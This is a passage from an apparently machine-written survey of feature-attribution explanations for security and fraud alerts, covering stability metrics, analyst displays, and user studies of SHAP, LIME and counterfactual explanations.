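Dhanuka and Rastogi found that small changes to a standard explainer's starting values could make it select different events, especially when several chains of events explained the alert equally well. They added a method that averages over many possible explanations. Averaging gave steadier results but sometimes spread moderate importance over several events, which makes the explanation harder for an analyst to use.

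In the network audit, standard LIME chose the same top features on every run in 6 of the 12 combinations tested. In those six, the protocol-aware version's overlap averaged 0.58, which El-Mahmoud and colleagues present as variability that the standard method had hidden. But the protocol-aware version was more repeatable in the other six, averaging an overlap of 0.58 against 0.31 for standard LIME.

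The choice of reference can matter more than the choice of method. When El-Mahmoud and colleagues altered records to fool the network, standard DeepLIFT's attributions changed the most of the eight versions, and protocol-aware DeepLIFT's changed the least. The two differed only in their reference, which was all zeros for standard DeepLIFT and a real training record close to the classifier's decision threshold for the protocol-aware version.

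Kalakoti and colleagues also found DeepLIFT the most stable, with a maximum change of 0.0008 between nearby cases, compared with 0.02 for SHAP, 0.18 for integrated gradients and 0.36 for LIME. Their formula measures the distance between attributions without rescaling them first, so a method that produces smaller numbers can look more stable than it is.

Instability is a good reason to distrust an attribution, but stability is only weak evidence that it is correct. A program that ranked the features the same way for every alert would be perfectly stable. And if a small change to the case makes the anomaly score jump, a faithful attribution should change too.

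### When methods disagree

Explanation methods often rank the features of the same data differently. El-Mahmoud and colleagues compared 66 pairs of classifier and explanation method on each data set. The average rank correlation was between 0.26 and 0.31, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Some of this disagreement came from comparing different classifiers. But when they explained the same neural network with LIME and SHAP on one data set, the correlation was −0.14, so features ranked high by one method tended slightly to rank low in the other.

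Two methods can disagree because they use different references, even if neither has failed. The Shapley values for alert A, for example, change with the reference, although each version is calculated correctly. A tester should therefore first check whether the methods use the same reference. If they do, a deletion test can show which ranking better reflects the detector.

Agreement between attribution methods is also weaker evidence than it looks. The protocol-aware versions of DeepLIFT and integrated gradients correlated with each other above 0.9 on three data sets, but they explained the same network and chose their reference by the same rule. If the reference is unsuitable, both will probably be wrong in the same way.

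### Comparing attributions with expert knowledge

Experts should list the features they consider relevant before they see any attributions. The tester can then check whether the attributions match the experts' expectations by counting how many of those features the method ranks near the top. Analysts in Tallinn named five features, including how often the rule behind the alert normally fires and how similar the alert is to others. On average, DeepLIFT placed 3.4 of the five in its top five, LIME 2.6, SHAP 2.4 and integrated gradients 1.7.

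Kalakoti and colleagues conclude that this agreement validates the explanations. It shows that the methods often pointed to features analysts care about, but the analysts gave one list for all alerts, so a correct explanation would score badly if an alert was important for an unusual reason. In addition, one of the five features is the output of another program, which marks alerts as outliers. An analyst who sees that feature at the top still has to find out why the program marked the alert as an outlier.

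The researchers also report the share of total attribution that fell on the five features. For DeepLIFT, this share averaged 0.78 with a standard deviation of 25, which would be impossible if every share lay between 0 and 1. Positive and negative attributions can cancel and bring the total close to zero, and dividing by such a small total produces very large shares, so the average is not informative.

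El-Mahmoud and colleagues used a separate list of six to eight features for each type of attack. For each type, the best method placed between 40% and 63% of the listed features in its top 15, but no method was best for every type. Protocol-aware LIME averaged 6%, although it had been the best at finding altered features.

When an attribution contradicts the experts, the attribution may be unfaithful to the detector, the detector may rely on an artefact, or the experts may have missed something. A deletion test can help tell which. If removing the surprising feature barely changes the anomaly score, the attribution is probably wrong. If the score drops sharply, the detector does use the feature, and someone should check how the data were recorded before dismissing either the detector or the experts.

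### Attributions made to mislead

Someone who controls a model can also deliberately make its attributions misleading. El-Mahmoud and colleagues cite Slack and colleagues (2020), who showed that a model can detect the artificial cases LIME and SHAP generate and respond to them differently. Suppose a vendor's fraud model scores real payments by the customer's country but scores any impossible record by the amount. An explanation built largely from impossible records would wrongly attribute the score to the amount. A deletion test that also produced impossible records would then confirm the false explanation.

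El-Mahmoud and colleagues prove that if an explanation method queries the model only on records that obey the stated rules, two models that respond identically to all such records get the same attribution. This is a partial defence, because a vendor could no longer change the explanation by changing how the model treats impossible records. The same holds for a faithfulness test that uses only permitted records.

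However, a record can obey every stated rule and still never occur in real traffic, and a model could learn to recognise such records too. The protocol-aware versions of DeepLIFT and integrated gradients also don't guarantee that every record they use is permitted. El-Mahmoud and colleagues did not test attacks aimed at the explanations, so it is unknown how well their methods would resist them. A buyer who doubts a vendor's explanations can make deception harder by running deletion tests with values from similar real records, because the resulting test records are harder for the model to distinguish from real traffic.

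## What to show beside the importance scores

Even a faithful attribution can leave an analyst unable to decide. In alert B, with 26 logins and 350 MB downloaded, each feature has a Shapley value of 11.3. A day with 14 logins and 650 MB would get the same anomaly score and Shapley values, because each feature would be just as far from its average in the opposite direction. The analyst can't tell the two days apart from these scores, even though large downloads on few logins could be data theft and small downloads on many logins could be a bad connection.

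Extra information on the display takes time to read. If an extra line takes five seconds, an analyst with 109 alerts a day spends another nine minutes reading. *AI in cybersecurity shifts the burden from alerts to explanations*, from the University at Buffalo, describes a study based on 32 interviews with security professionals. They now had fewer cases, each with dense supporting information, instead of hundreds of small alerts. The researcher calls this burden "explanation load". Each addition to the display should therefore answer a question that could change the analyst's decision.

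### Direction, range and comparison group

The direction of a deviation costs only a word: "downloads 900 MB, high". But "high" needs a comparison.

A reference range gives the analyst that comparison. On 95% of normal days, the account makes 12 to 28 logins, and on 95% it downloads 304 to 696 MB. These ranges can cause false alarms, because each normal value has a 5% chance of falling outside its range. A record with fifty features will have two or three such values on an ordinary day. The ranges can also falsely reassure the analyst. Both of B's values are inside their ranges, so a display that coloured such values green would show the whole alert in green.

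The range also depends on which days and which accounts the designer treats as normal. For a payroll account, 900 MB at the end of the month may be unusual compared with the past three weeks but ordinary compared with earlier month-ends. Comparing the account with its peers can quickly point to a harmless cause. If every account in the department downloaded an extra 400 MB on the same morning, a software update is a likely reason, although an attack on the whole department could look the same.

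A badly chosen peer group can hide a theft. For example, a 900 MB transfer looks small when the peers are database administrators who move gigabytes every day. The display should name the group and give its size. If the detector was trained only on the account's own history, the display should also label the peer comparison as separate evidence, because the comparison did not affect the score.

### Paired values and counterfactuals

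For a broken relation, the analyst needs the range of one feature given the other. If $x$ is the number of logins in standard deviations from average, the 95% range for downloads in MB is

$$500+90x\;\pm\;1.96\times 43.6,$$

where 43.6 is the standard deviation of downloads on days with the same number of logins. For B, $x$ is 1.5, so the range is about 550 to 720 MB, and 350 MB is far below it.

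This line can also mislead, because predicting downloads from logins suggests that the downloads are the problem, although the problem could be the logins, as in alert C. "26 logins and 350 MB rarely occur together" is more neutral. With many features, the display should include only the pairs with the largest interaction scores.

A counterfactual is a change that would have made the case normal, so it requires an alert threshold. In the running example, the share of normal days that score above $s$ is $e^{-(s-1.0075)}$, so a threshold of 7.9 would flag about one normal day in 1,000. With 20 logins, A would have stayed below that threshold at 662 MB or less. Changing only the number of logins would not have brought A below the threshold, because its score would still have been at least 9.0. B would have stayed below the threshold with at least 487 MB, or with 20 logins instead of 26.

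*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) recommends counterfactuals for security work because they suggest what to investigate. For B, the analyst could look for missing downloads or for six logins that shouldn't count. But she might mistake the change for the cause, and anyone who sees the line learns how much they can download without an alert. Counterfactuals also take effort to read. In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, Rajhans (2026) found that 24 participants needed more time for them than for short written reasons.

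### How likely the alert is to be right

Analysts can mistake an anomaly score for a measure of confidence. Nobody should believe the estimate, from the formula above, that only one normal day in about two quintillion would score as high as A. No account has enough history to show how often such extreme days occur, and a logging error is far more likely. A statement such as "higher than on any of the past 250 days" is easier to defend.

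Analysts need the outcomes of earlier alerts to estimate how likely a new one is to be real. Suppose the detector has raised 20 alerts mainly for high downloads. Analysts confirmed 3, dismissed 15 and never resolved 2. The confirmed share of the 18 resolved alerts is 17%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be between 6% and 39%. The display should therefore show the counts. It should include only alerts from the current version of the detector, since retraining or analyst feedback can change which cases it flags.

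If earlier analysts dismissed real thefts, though, their record will encourage the next analyst to do the same.

Individual past cases are more concrete than a success rate. An analyst who sees that the last 900 MB day was a backup knows what to check first. But cases with similar numbers may have different causes, as with the meter fault and the intruder in C. Where possible, the display should show both a confirmed case and a dismissed one, so that the examples don't bias the analyst toward one answer.

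The attribution itself may be uncertain too. Dhanuka and Rastogi calculate how much the importance of each connection varies across possible explanations, but they leave this out of their report to the analyst. They plan to draw uncertain connections as fuzzy lines.

### Records that could explain the alert

The detector has no feature for a training course or a planned backup, so the display has to get harmless explanations from other sources, such as the calendar of planned changes, the list of authorised scans and the log entries behind each value. A link to the whole log isn't enough, because analysts may not find the relevant entry in time, as Moosmann and colleagues observed. For a download alert, the display could list the three largest transfers.

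These records also have limits. An empty calendar doesn't prove that nobody planned anything, and an attacker could copy data during a scheduled backup. Before accepting the explanation, the analyst should check that it accounts for the size and timing of the deviation.

### The full display for alert A

The display below adds hypothetical records to the running example. Its contributions use the minimising definition, with a separate score for the combination.

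| Line | Alert A |
|---|---|
| Finding | 900 MB downloaded, about 500 MB expected with 20 logins |
| Source records | Two largest transfers: 400 MB at 14:02 and 400 MB at 14:02, both with transfer number 8841 |
| Known events | None in the calendar |
| Peers | Five accounts in the same team downloaded 430 to 610 MB |
| Normal ranges | 12 to 28 logins, 304 to 696 MB |
| Range for this pair | 415 to 585 MB with 20 logins |
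| Would clear the alert | 662 MB or less with 20 logins |
| Anomaly score | 43.1 (threshold 7.9), higher than on any of the past 250 days |
| Contributions | Logins alone 0, downloads alone 8.0, combination 34.1 |
| Past alerts for high downloads | 3 real, 15 false, 2 unresolved |

The analyst can reject this alert because the source records show the same transfer number on both entries, which suggests the double-counting error described earlier. Without the duplicate, the day scores 1.0. If the transfer numbers had differed, nothing in the display would have justified rejecting the alert, and she would have had to find out what the account downloaded.

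The source records and known events come directly after the finding because they are the most likely to refute it. The ranges, the score and the contributions mostly repeat that the day was unusual, and an analyst who read them first might accept the finding before she reached the duplicate record.

### The full display for alert B

| Line | Alert B |
|---|---|
| Finding | 26 logins and 350 MB rarely occur together |
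| Source records | Six logins came from the same device within a minute of a lost connection |
| Known events | The remote-access service failed repeatedly between 10:05 and 10:40 |
| Peers | Four of five accounts in the same team had 4 to 7 more logins than usual |
| Normal ranges | 12 to 28 logins, 304 to 696 MB (both values inside) |
| Range for this pair | 550 to 720 MB with 26 logins |
| Would clear the alert | At least 487 MB with 26 logins, or 20 logins with 350 MB |
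| Anomaly score | 23.5 (threshold 7.9), higher than on any of the past 250 days |
| Contributions | Logins alone 1.1, downloads alone 1.1, combination 20.3 |
| Past alerts for this combination | 2, both unresolved |

For B, the known events line gives the analyst a reason to reject the alert. The service failure explains why the account reconnected, and the source records show that six of the 26 logins were reconnections. Without those six, the day has 20 logins and 350 MB and scores 6.9, which is below the threshold. The peers had extra logins too, as expected if the service was at fault. The counterfactual line helps because it shows that removing six logins is enough to bring the score below the threshold.

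Ten lines are too many to read for every alert. The display could show the finding, the source records and the known events first, and the rest on request.

Some detectors score sequences of events, which don't fit in a table of values. *CyberShapley* (2025) explains alerts from an LSTM, a neural network that processes events in order. It draws the events in an alert as small connected graphs and highlights the most important events, so that the analyst can focus on those and ignore the rest. Unlike a ranked list, the graphs show how the events are related. But ignoring the rest is safe only if the importance scores are right, and the event that would show the alert to be harmless may well have a low score.

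### What analysts say they want

For *Towards XAI in the SOC*, Eriksson and Grov interviewed ten people who worked in or supported one security centre, and showed them an alert from a hand-written rule and one from a neural network. The network was a classifier trained on labelled attacks, not an unsupervised detector. The interviewees saw its alert both without an explanation and with the top three features from LIME and from SHAP, a summary of the training data and a short text.

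They saw no difference in analysis time between the two types of alert, but thought that the network's alerts required more knowledge. One person nevertheless said that LIME and SHAP sped up the work by showing features "I never would have thought of checking". The top SHAP feature was an obscure network protocol setting. Such a feature could be a new clue or an artefact of the training data, and we can't tell which from an interview.

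When asked what makes a good alert, the interviewees wanted to know:

- what kind of attack the rule or model was looking for, with an example for comparison
- where the sensor was and which machines belonged to the organisation
- how colleagues had handled earlier alerts of the same type
- how accurate the rule or model had been in the past

Many also wanted to understand the model in general, beyond what LIME and SHAP showed about one alert. This surprised Eriksson and Grov, who had expected such details to matter only to developers.

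*Too Much to Trust?* (Rastogi, Pant and colleagues, 2025), the larger industry study, draws on a survey of 248 people and 24 interviews. Analysts wanted the reasoning behind an alert and its context, not just a result on a dashboard. The researchers propose matching the amount of detail to the analyst's role and the urgency of the case. A front-line analyst would first see a short summary, while a specialist could open the Shapley values.

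These are stated preferences, and neither study measured whether the requested information led to better decisions. Participants in the survey were willing to accept the output of a less accurate system if its explanation seemed relevant and supported by evidence. A display that met all their wishes might therefore make them accept more false alerts.

### When a shorter display worked better

*ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) tested an assistant that chooses which groups of features to show for each alert, such as packet counts or the contents of the traffic. The assistant learned what to show from simulated analysts, which were programs trained to request information until they could classify an alert. The display showed each chosen feature beside its mean, median and most common value in past data. SHAP scores showed the evidence for and against each type of attack,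 but the assistant didn't recommend an answer. The alerts and scores came from trained classifiers.

Only one of the thirteen participants had used an intrusion detection system before. Each participant classified four alerts with every display. The classifier was right about two of these alerts, raised a false alarm on the third, and missed an attack in the fourth.

| | All features | ContextBuddy's selection | Selection, with the option to see all |
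|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 65.4% | 86.5% | 65.4% |
| Average time per alert | 187 seconds | 142 seconds | 183 seconds |
| Correct on the false alarm | 0 of 13 | 7 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Correct on the missed attack | 11 of 13 | 12 of 13 | 8 of 13 |

Participants gave 45 correct answers out of 52 with the shorter display, compared with 34 when they saw every feature. Seven of the 11 additional correct answers were on the false alarm, which is encouraging because most alerts are false. Yet participants reported slightly more trust in the explanations when they saw every feature.

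The study doesn't show that SHAP scores or historical averages helped. Participants rated their trust in the explanations in every condition, so they apparently always had them, and the main difference was how many features they saw. Fatigue or harder alerts could explain the poor result of the version that let participants see all the features, because it always came last and used the same four alerts for everyone. Showing only a selection of features can also hide a broken relation like the one in B.

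### Written explanations

A program can put the feature values, contributions and normal ranges into a prompt, and a language model can turn them into a paragraph. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* describes one such system, PAIEL by Kaneko and colleagues, which adds network protocol details and other context to the prompt. Analysts judged its explanations more accurate and easier to act on than the baseline model's, but their judgments don't show whether the explanations would improve their decisions about alerts.

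The text can easily go beyond what the detector computed. For A, a model might write: "The account downloaded 900 MB, 400 MB more than expected, which suggests that someone is stealing data with a stolen password." The first half comes from the record, but the second can only come from the model's general knowledge of attacks, because the detector has no information about passwords or theft. The sentence reads as one finding, so the analyst may think the detector found evidence of a thief.

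For B, a model that received only the two contributions of 11.3 might write that logins and downloads were both unusually high, when downloads were low. A fixed template such as "350 MB downloaded, 550 to 720 MB expected" would avoid this mistake. Designers can also test whether the text depends on the attribution by giving the model the same record with the contributions swapped and checking whether the text names a different feature.

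*AnomalyExplainerBot* (Balasubramanian, Kankanamge and colleagues, 2025) describes a chatbot, AnomalyExplainer, that finds and explains anomalies in computer logs. A trained classifier labels each log entry as normal or anomalous. The program then reads the classifier's attention weights, which show how strongly its internal layers link each word to the others. It averages these weights to find the words that get the most attention, and it lists the layers that concentrate on few words. GPT-4o, a language model, writes the replies. Users can also open charts of the attention weights and of attribution scores.

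The chatbot's replies include the anomaly's severity, possible causes and recommended actions. The classifier outputs only a label, so this information has to come from GPT-4o. Attention also may not show which words determined the label, because a word can receive a lot of attention without changing it. Checking this would require a deletion test.

Thirteen people tried the chatbot, including one security analyst. Ten found it easy or very easy to use, and most rated its explanations helpful. They most valued the reasons and suggested actions, the parts least closely tied to the classifier. Seven found the charts not useful or didn't use them, partly because the charts often failed to load. The study collected only opinions, so it doesn't show whether the chatbot helped anyone judge an anomaly correctly.

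### Explanations that people found helpful but that misled them

*Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models* (Stropeni, Zaccaria and colleagues, 2025) compared what people thought of an explanation with whether they reached the right verdict. The paper's system, CONVAD, inspects pictures of manufactured products and other objects. It first estimates whether the picture shows certain concepts, such as "hole" or "visible ink" on a hazelnut, then calculates an anomaly score from those estimates. The explanation lists the concepts that contributed most to the score. A second part of the system compares image features and can also raise an alert, but the concepts determined the result in about 90% of cases. CONVAD isn't purely unsupervised, because it trains on real or artificial examples of defects.

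The CONVAD paper compares its method with AnomalyGPT and Anomaly-OV, which use language models to describe anomalies in words. It argues that a description written after the decision may not reflect what drove the decision. In CONVAD, the listed concepts are part of the calculation.

In an online study, 32 participants gave 582 responses. For each, they saw a picture, the system's verdict and explanation, and sometimes a map of the suspicious area. They said whether the verdict looked correct and whether the explanation helped. The researchers counted an explanation as misleading if the participant found it at least partly helpful but misjudged whether the verdict was correct.

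| | CONVAD | Anomaly-OV | AnomalyGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated fully helpful | 55.6% | 59.2% | 33.2% |
| At least partly helpful, and participant judged correctly | 73.5% | 60.7% | 33.2% |
| At least partly helpful, but participant judged wrongly | 3.1% | 11.7% | 18.4% |

Participants rated Anomaly-OV's explanations fully helpful slightly more often than CONVAD's, but Anomaly-OV's explanations misled them almost four times as often. A survey of helpfulness alone would have ranked Anomaly-OV first instead of CONVAD.

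Stropeni and colleagues attribute this result to the close link between CONVAD's concepts and its score. The systems also differed in their verdicts and in whether they showed a map, so the explanation format may not be the only reason. The percentages also cover all responses, not just those where the system was wrong. If a system is wrong in 10 of 200 cases and its explanations persuade people to accept 6 of those errors, the misleading rate is only 3%, even though people accepted most of the errors.

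## What experiments with analysts have found

Researchers test whether an explanation improves decisions by comparing people who see it with people who see the same alert and score without it. In most of these comparisons, feature-importance scores made little or no difference to accuracy, although in two studies they made people more confident. Of the seven studies below, five used trained classifiers, one used recommendations from a fixed rule template, and one used a simulated AI. None used alerts from an unsupervised anomaly detector.

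### Students judging alerts with and without SHAP

In *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019) asked 159 students to decide whether alerts from random-forest classifiers were correct.

In the first experiment, the classifier used five facts from census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The 102 undergraduates judged ten alerts, first with the five facts and the classifier's confidence score, then with SHAP values added. They were right 59% of the time before seeing SHAP values and 61% afterwards. An equivalence test, which checks whether a difference is small enough to ignore, ruled out a change of more than 5 percentage points. In a separate round, students rated their mental effort at 4.7 out of 9 without SHAP values and 4.8 with them.

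This design may have hidden some benefit of the SHAP values, because the students had already committed to an answer when they saw them. So in the second experiment, 57 people, mainly graduate students, saw each alert only once. Each participant saw half the alerts with SHAP values and half without. The classifier used 13 features to predict whether a school pupil would pass mathematics.

The second experiment found no significant effect either, but its estimate is very imprecise. SHAP values multiplied the odds of a correct answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) by about 1.13, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.49 to 2.6. For someone who is right 60% of the time without SHAP, that interval corresponds to being right between 42% and 80% of the time with it. Only the first experiment therefore supports the conclusion that SHAP made no practical difference.

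Weerts and colleagues found that SHAP values changed what people paid attention to for 5 of the 14 alerts. For one pupil, 2 of 20 participants without SHAP mentioned the number of absences when they explained their decision, compared with 11 of 29 who had SHAP. But a feature can raise the classifier's score equally in a true alert and a false one, so looking at it more closely doesn't necessarily show which kind of alert it is.

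The students in the first experiment also wrote 22 group reports on how they had decided. Apart from the facts about the person, they mentioned the confidence score most often. Some groups used SHAP to correct it. One group distrusted a low score because SHAP showed that a capital gain had pulled it down, which made no sense to them for a prediction of high income. The reliance on the score worried the researchers because raw confidence scores often don't match how often a classifier is right.

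### Two studies with the same fraud analysts

*How Can I Choose an Explainer?* (Jesus and colleagues, 2021) tested explanations with three professional fraud analysts, who reviewed real card payments to an online merchant. The paper reported that explanations significantly increased accuracy. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2024) repeated the study with the same analysts and new payments and found no benefit.

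Both studies used the merchant's own fraud classifier, but the second came closer to the analysts' normal work:

| | Jesus and colleagues | Amarasinghe and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Share of payments that were fraudulent | 50%, by resampling | 15%, the actual rate |
| Possible decisions | Approve or decline | Approve, decline or pass to a senior analyst |
| Main outcome | Accuracy and related measures | Revenue lost through wrong decisions |
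| Payments per condition | 200 without explanations, 300 with | 500 |
| Meaningless explanations for comparison | None | Random features and irrelevant features |

Accuracy counts every mistake equally, but the merchant loses more from approving a fraud than from declining a genuine purchase. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore measured lost revenue as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned. With their cost estimates, the formula is

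$$\text{loss}=\frac{3\,V_{\text{missed}}+0.8\,V_{\text{declined}}}{4\,V_{\text{genuine}}},$$

where $V_{\text{missed}}$ is the value of the frauds that analysts approved, $V_{\text{declined}}$ the value of the genuine purchases they declined, and $V_{\text{genuine}}$ the value of all genuine purchases. Approving a fraudulent payment of $100 counts as a loss of $300, because the merchant loses the goods, pays charges and may attract more fraud. Declining a genuine purchase of $100 costs $80. Half of the customers would pay another way, which leaves an expected loss of $50, and a 10% chance of losing $300 in future business adds $30.

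The analysts saw only payments with mid-range risk scores, because the system approved or declined nearly all the others automatically. Explanations listed the six features with the largest contributions, with those that pointed towards fraud in red and those that pointed away from it in green. TreeInterpreter is another attribution method for tree-based models. The irrelevant explanations used details such as the seconds in the time of purchase.

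| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Seconds per payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment data | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 79 |
| Data and risk score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 51 |
| Data, score and SHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 67 |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 66 |
| Data, score and LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 58 |
| Data, score and random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 56 |
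| Data, score and irrelevant features | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 62 |

The risk score made the analysts 28 seconds faster and raised accuracy by about 6 percentage points. It barely changed lost revenue, since the analysts declined fewer genuine purchases but caught no more frauds. Adding explanations did not significantly change lost revenue, accuracy or the share of payments that analysts passed to a senior colleague. SHAP slowed them by 16 seconds and TreeInterpreter by 14. Some of the delay with SHAP may have come from unfamiliarity, because SHAP was the first explanation they saw in this study.

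The analysts caught 49% of frauds with the score alone and about 39% with explanations. Each condition contained only about 75 frauds, so the drop could easily be due to chance. The drop was similar or larger with the meaningless explanations, so the content of the explanations probably didn't cause it. The analysts went through the conditions in a fixed order, and they may have become more willing to approve payments as the study went on. Still, the study is too small to rule out that explanations made them miss more fraud.

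Amarasinghe and colleagues attribute the different conclusions to their more realistic design. The change in outcome measure can't fully explain the difference, because explanations didn't improve plain accuracy in the second study either. The share of fraud used to calculate accuracy can't fully explain it either, because applying the second study's error rates to a sample that is half fraud gives an accuracy of 69% with the score alone and 64% to 65% with real explanations.

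The analysts may have behaved differently in the first study, though. When half the payments are fraudulent, an explanation that makes people more suspicious can look useful. Suppose the explanation leads analysts to decline 20 more of every 100 frauds and 10 more of every 100 genuine purchases. Accuracy rises by 5 percentage points if half the payments are fraudulent, but falls by 5.5 if only 15% are. The first study also had smaller samples, so its gain could be partly chance. By the time the second study began, the analysts had already worked with such explanations. The two studies differ in too many ways to show which of these factors mattered most.

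### Eight Shapley versions and no gain in accuracy

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues ran a larger test with 37 participants and 3,735 case reviews. Five participants were professional fraud analysts, and most of the others knew machine learning well. The participants judged cases from five data sets, which covered card fraud, two kinds of credit risk, income, and health risks in pregnancy. The alerts and scores came from two kinds of trained classifier, logistic regression and LightGBM, which combines many decision trees.

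For each case, participants saw the risk score and how it ranked among other cases, and they could open the raw values. Most cases came with a bar chart of the four features with the largest Shapley values and short texts such as "Age value of 70 is high". Each chart used one of the eight versions of Shapley values. The other cases had no explanation, as a control. Participants decided whether the case was a risk, rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and said whether the explanation was clear or confusing.

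The table gives the results as odds ratios. For accuracy and confidence, 1 means the same as with no explanation. For clarity, 1 means the average of all explanations.

| What stood in for absent features | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| The average case | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Random values from a fixed range | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
| Values from random cases (marginal) | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
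| Values drawn separately for each feature | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Values from similar cases (conditional) | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| A case changed to get another result (counterfactual) | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| Cases with scores in a chosen range | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

No version of the explanations reliably changed accuracy. The three that used the average case, similar cases or a counterfactual clearly raised confidence. An odds ratio of 1.58 means that someone with a 50% chance of reporting strong confidence without an explanation would have a 61% chance with one. Explanations didn't speed up reviews, and using zero as the reference made a typical review about 16% longer.

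Some versions may still have been useful. The highest estimate for accuracy, 1.19, has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.8 to 1.7. If participants were right 80% of the time without an explanation, that interval would range from a loss of 3 or 4 percentage points to a gain of 7. This could include an effect large enough to matter in a busy fraud team.

Two of the three versions that raised confidence most, the conditional and the counterfactual, were also the most likely to put the wrong feature first. The researchers' fast prediction of the Shapley values had the same top feature as a much slower and more careful calculation in 63% of cases for the conditional version, 53% for the counterfactual version, and between 80% and 90% for the other six. Some mismatches may be harmless swaps between two nearly equal features.

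### Studies that favour some explanations

In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) studied 288 people online, most of whom had little or no experience with loan decisions. Participants, in six groups, accepted or rejected loan applications described by 11 features. One group had no AI, and another saw a classifier's recommendation, its confidence and its overall accuracy of 83%. The other four groups saw the same information plus one of four explanations: similar past applications, SHAP values, an if–then rule, or counterfactuals, which were three altered copies of the application that would have received the opposite recommendation.

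All participants practised on eight applications with feedback and then judged eight more without it, for a small bonus per correct decision. The researchers deliberately included three applications that the classifier got wrong in the final eight, to see how people handled bad advice.

Cau and Spano expected SHAP values to give the highest accuracy, but SHAP did not. They write in their abstract that counterfactuals improved accuracy, but neither explanation had a statistically significant effect in the planned analysis. They required a p-value below 0.01 because they were testing several hypotheses, and the p-values were 0.015 for counterfactuals and 0.035 for SHAP.

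The claim depends more on a follow-up analysis, which separated cases where the classifier was right from those where it was wrong. Counterfactuals multiplied the odds of a correct decision by about 2.4 when the classifier was wrong. For example, someone with a 25% chance of judging such a case correctly would have about a 44% chance with counterfactuals. The benefit was much smaller when the classifier was right, and Cau and Spano suggest that counterfactuals may confuse people in those cases. But their coefficients imply that counterfactuals left the odds of a correct decision almost unchanged there rather than lowering them.

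If this result held up, it would be very useful for alert displays, because people would reject more wrong alerts without rejecting more sound ones. But the researchers hadn't planned this analysis, and it is based on three wrong recommendations. Their stated baseline was the group without AI, so the estimate may not show the effect of adding counterfactuals to a recommendation. Participants also found counterfactuals harder to understand than SHAP values, so they would probably have preferred SHAP if surveyed.

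Rajhans reported larger differences in a study of simulated security alerts. The participants were 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students, and each classified 16 alerts as a real threat, a harmless anomaly or a false positive. The recommendations came from a fixed template that used a GPT language model, not from a trained classifier or an anomaly detector. Each participant saw four alerts with each type of explanation:

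| | Confidence bar | Written reasons | Counterfactual | Confidence bar and written reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 65% | 71% | 78% | 82% |
| Seconds per alert | 18.4 | 16.7 | 21.2 | 19.1 |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 37.5 | 42.1 | 58.3 | 49.6 |
| Trust score (0 to 100) | 54.2 | 62.7 | 71.4 | 77.9 |
| Decisions changed after reading | 12% | 18% | 19% | 23% |

In the combined display, participants could click a button to read the written reasons. They were significantly more accurate with this display than with the confidence bar or the written reasons alone, but not significantly more accurate than with the counterfactuals. The study did not test feature-importance scores or include a condition without an explanation. The confidence bar is the closest to a control because it resembles a bare score.

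The explanations may have helped by adding evidence. In one counterfactual, for example, participants read that the alert would have had a lower priority "if the source IP were not in a known threat list". The alert gave the address and other details but not its presence on the threat list, which could help an analyst decide. Feature-importance scores add no such context when the display already shows the feature values.

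The trust score, which Rajhans calls "trust calibration", came from a questionnaire about how much participants trusted the system, so it can't show whether they trusted the system more when the system was right. The share of changed decisions counts any change made after reading the explanation, including from right to wrong. Rajhans works for a security company and describes the design advice as preliminary because the study was small.

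### Following wrong advice

The loan study gives the most direct figures on how people respond to wrong advice. They show how often participants agreed with the classifier:

| | Classifier was confident | Classifier was not confident |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation was right | 88% | 57% |
| Recommendation was wrong | 79% | 72% |

Overall, participants followed 77% of the wrong recommendations and 69% of the right ones. They were correct in 52% of cases, but would have been correct in 62.5% if they had accepted every recommendation. High confidence multiplied the odds of agreeing with the classifier by about 3.4 across all cases, but the effect was much larger when the recommendation was right than when it was wrong.

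Not all of this agreement was automation bias, since an application that misled the classifier could also have misled a person who judged it without help. The figures combine several conditions, so it is unclear how often people would have made the same mistakes alone. However, the figures show that the participants couldn't tell good recommendations from bad ones, even after eight practice cases with feedback.

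In the study by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, people were also much less likely to decide correctly when the classifier's score was far from the truth. Here too, some cases may have been hard for both the people and the classifier. The researchers warn that the rise in confidence without a rise in accuracy creates a serious risk of automation bias. The warning is reasonable, but their results don't show that explanations made people accept more wrong alerts. Participants may have made the same decisions with more confidence.

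Higher confidence could still do harm if it stopped analysts from asking a colleague. In the experiment by Amarasinghe and colleagues, analysts could pass difficult payments to someone more senior. When real explanations accompanied the score, the share of decisions analysts felt sure about rose by more than 10 percentage points, but they passed on about as many payments as before. Analysts were significantly less confident with random or irrelevant explanations than with real ones, so they could evidently tell that those explanations were poor, but their decisions were about as good.

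Rajhans found that participants read written reasons quickly and sometimes accepted them uncritically, especially novices. Showing people less may sometimes reduce this mistake, since the shorter display that Singh and colleagues tested helped some beginners recognise a false alarm.

### Whether offline measures predict human results

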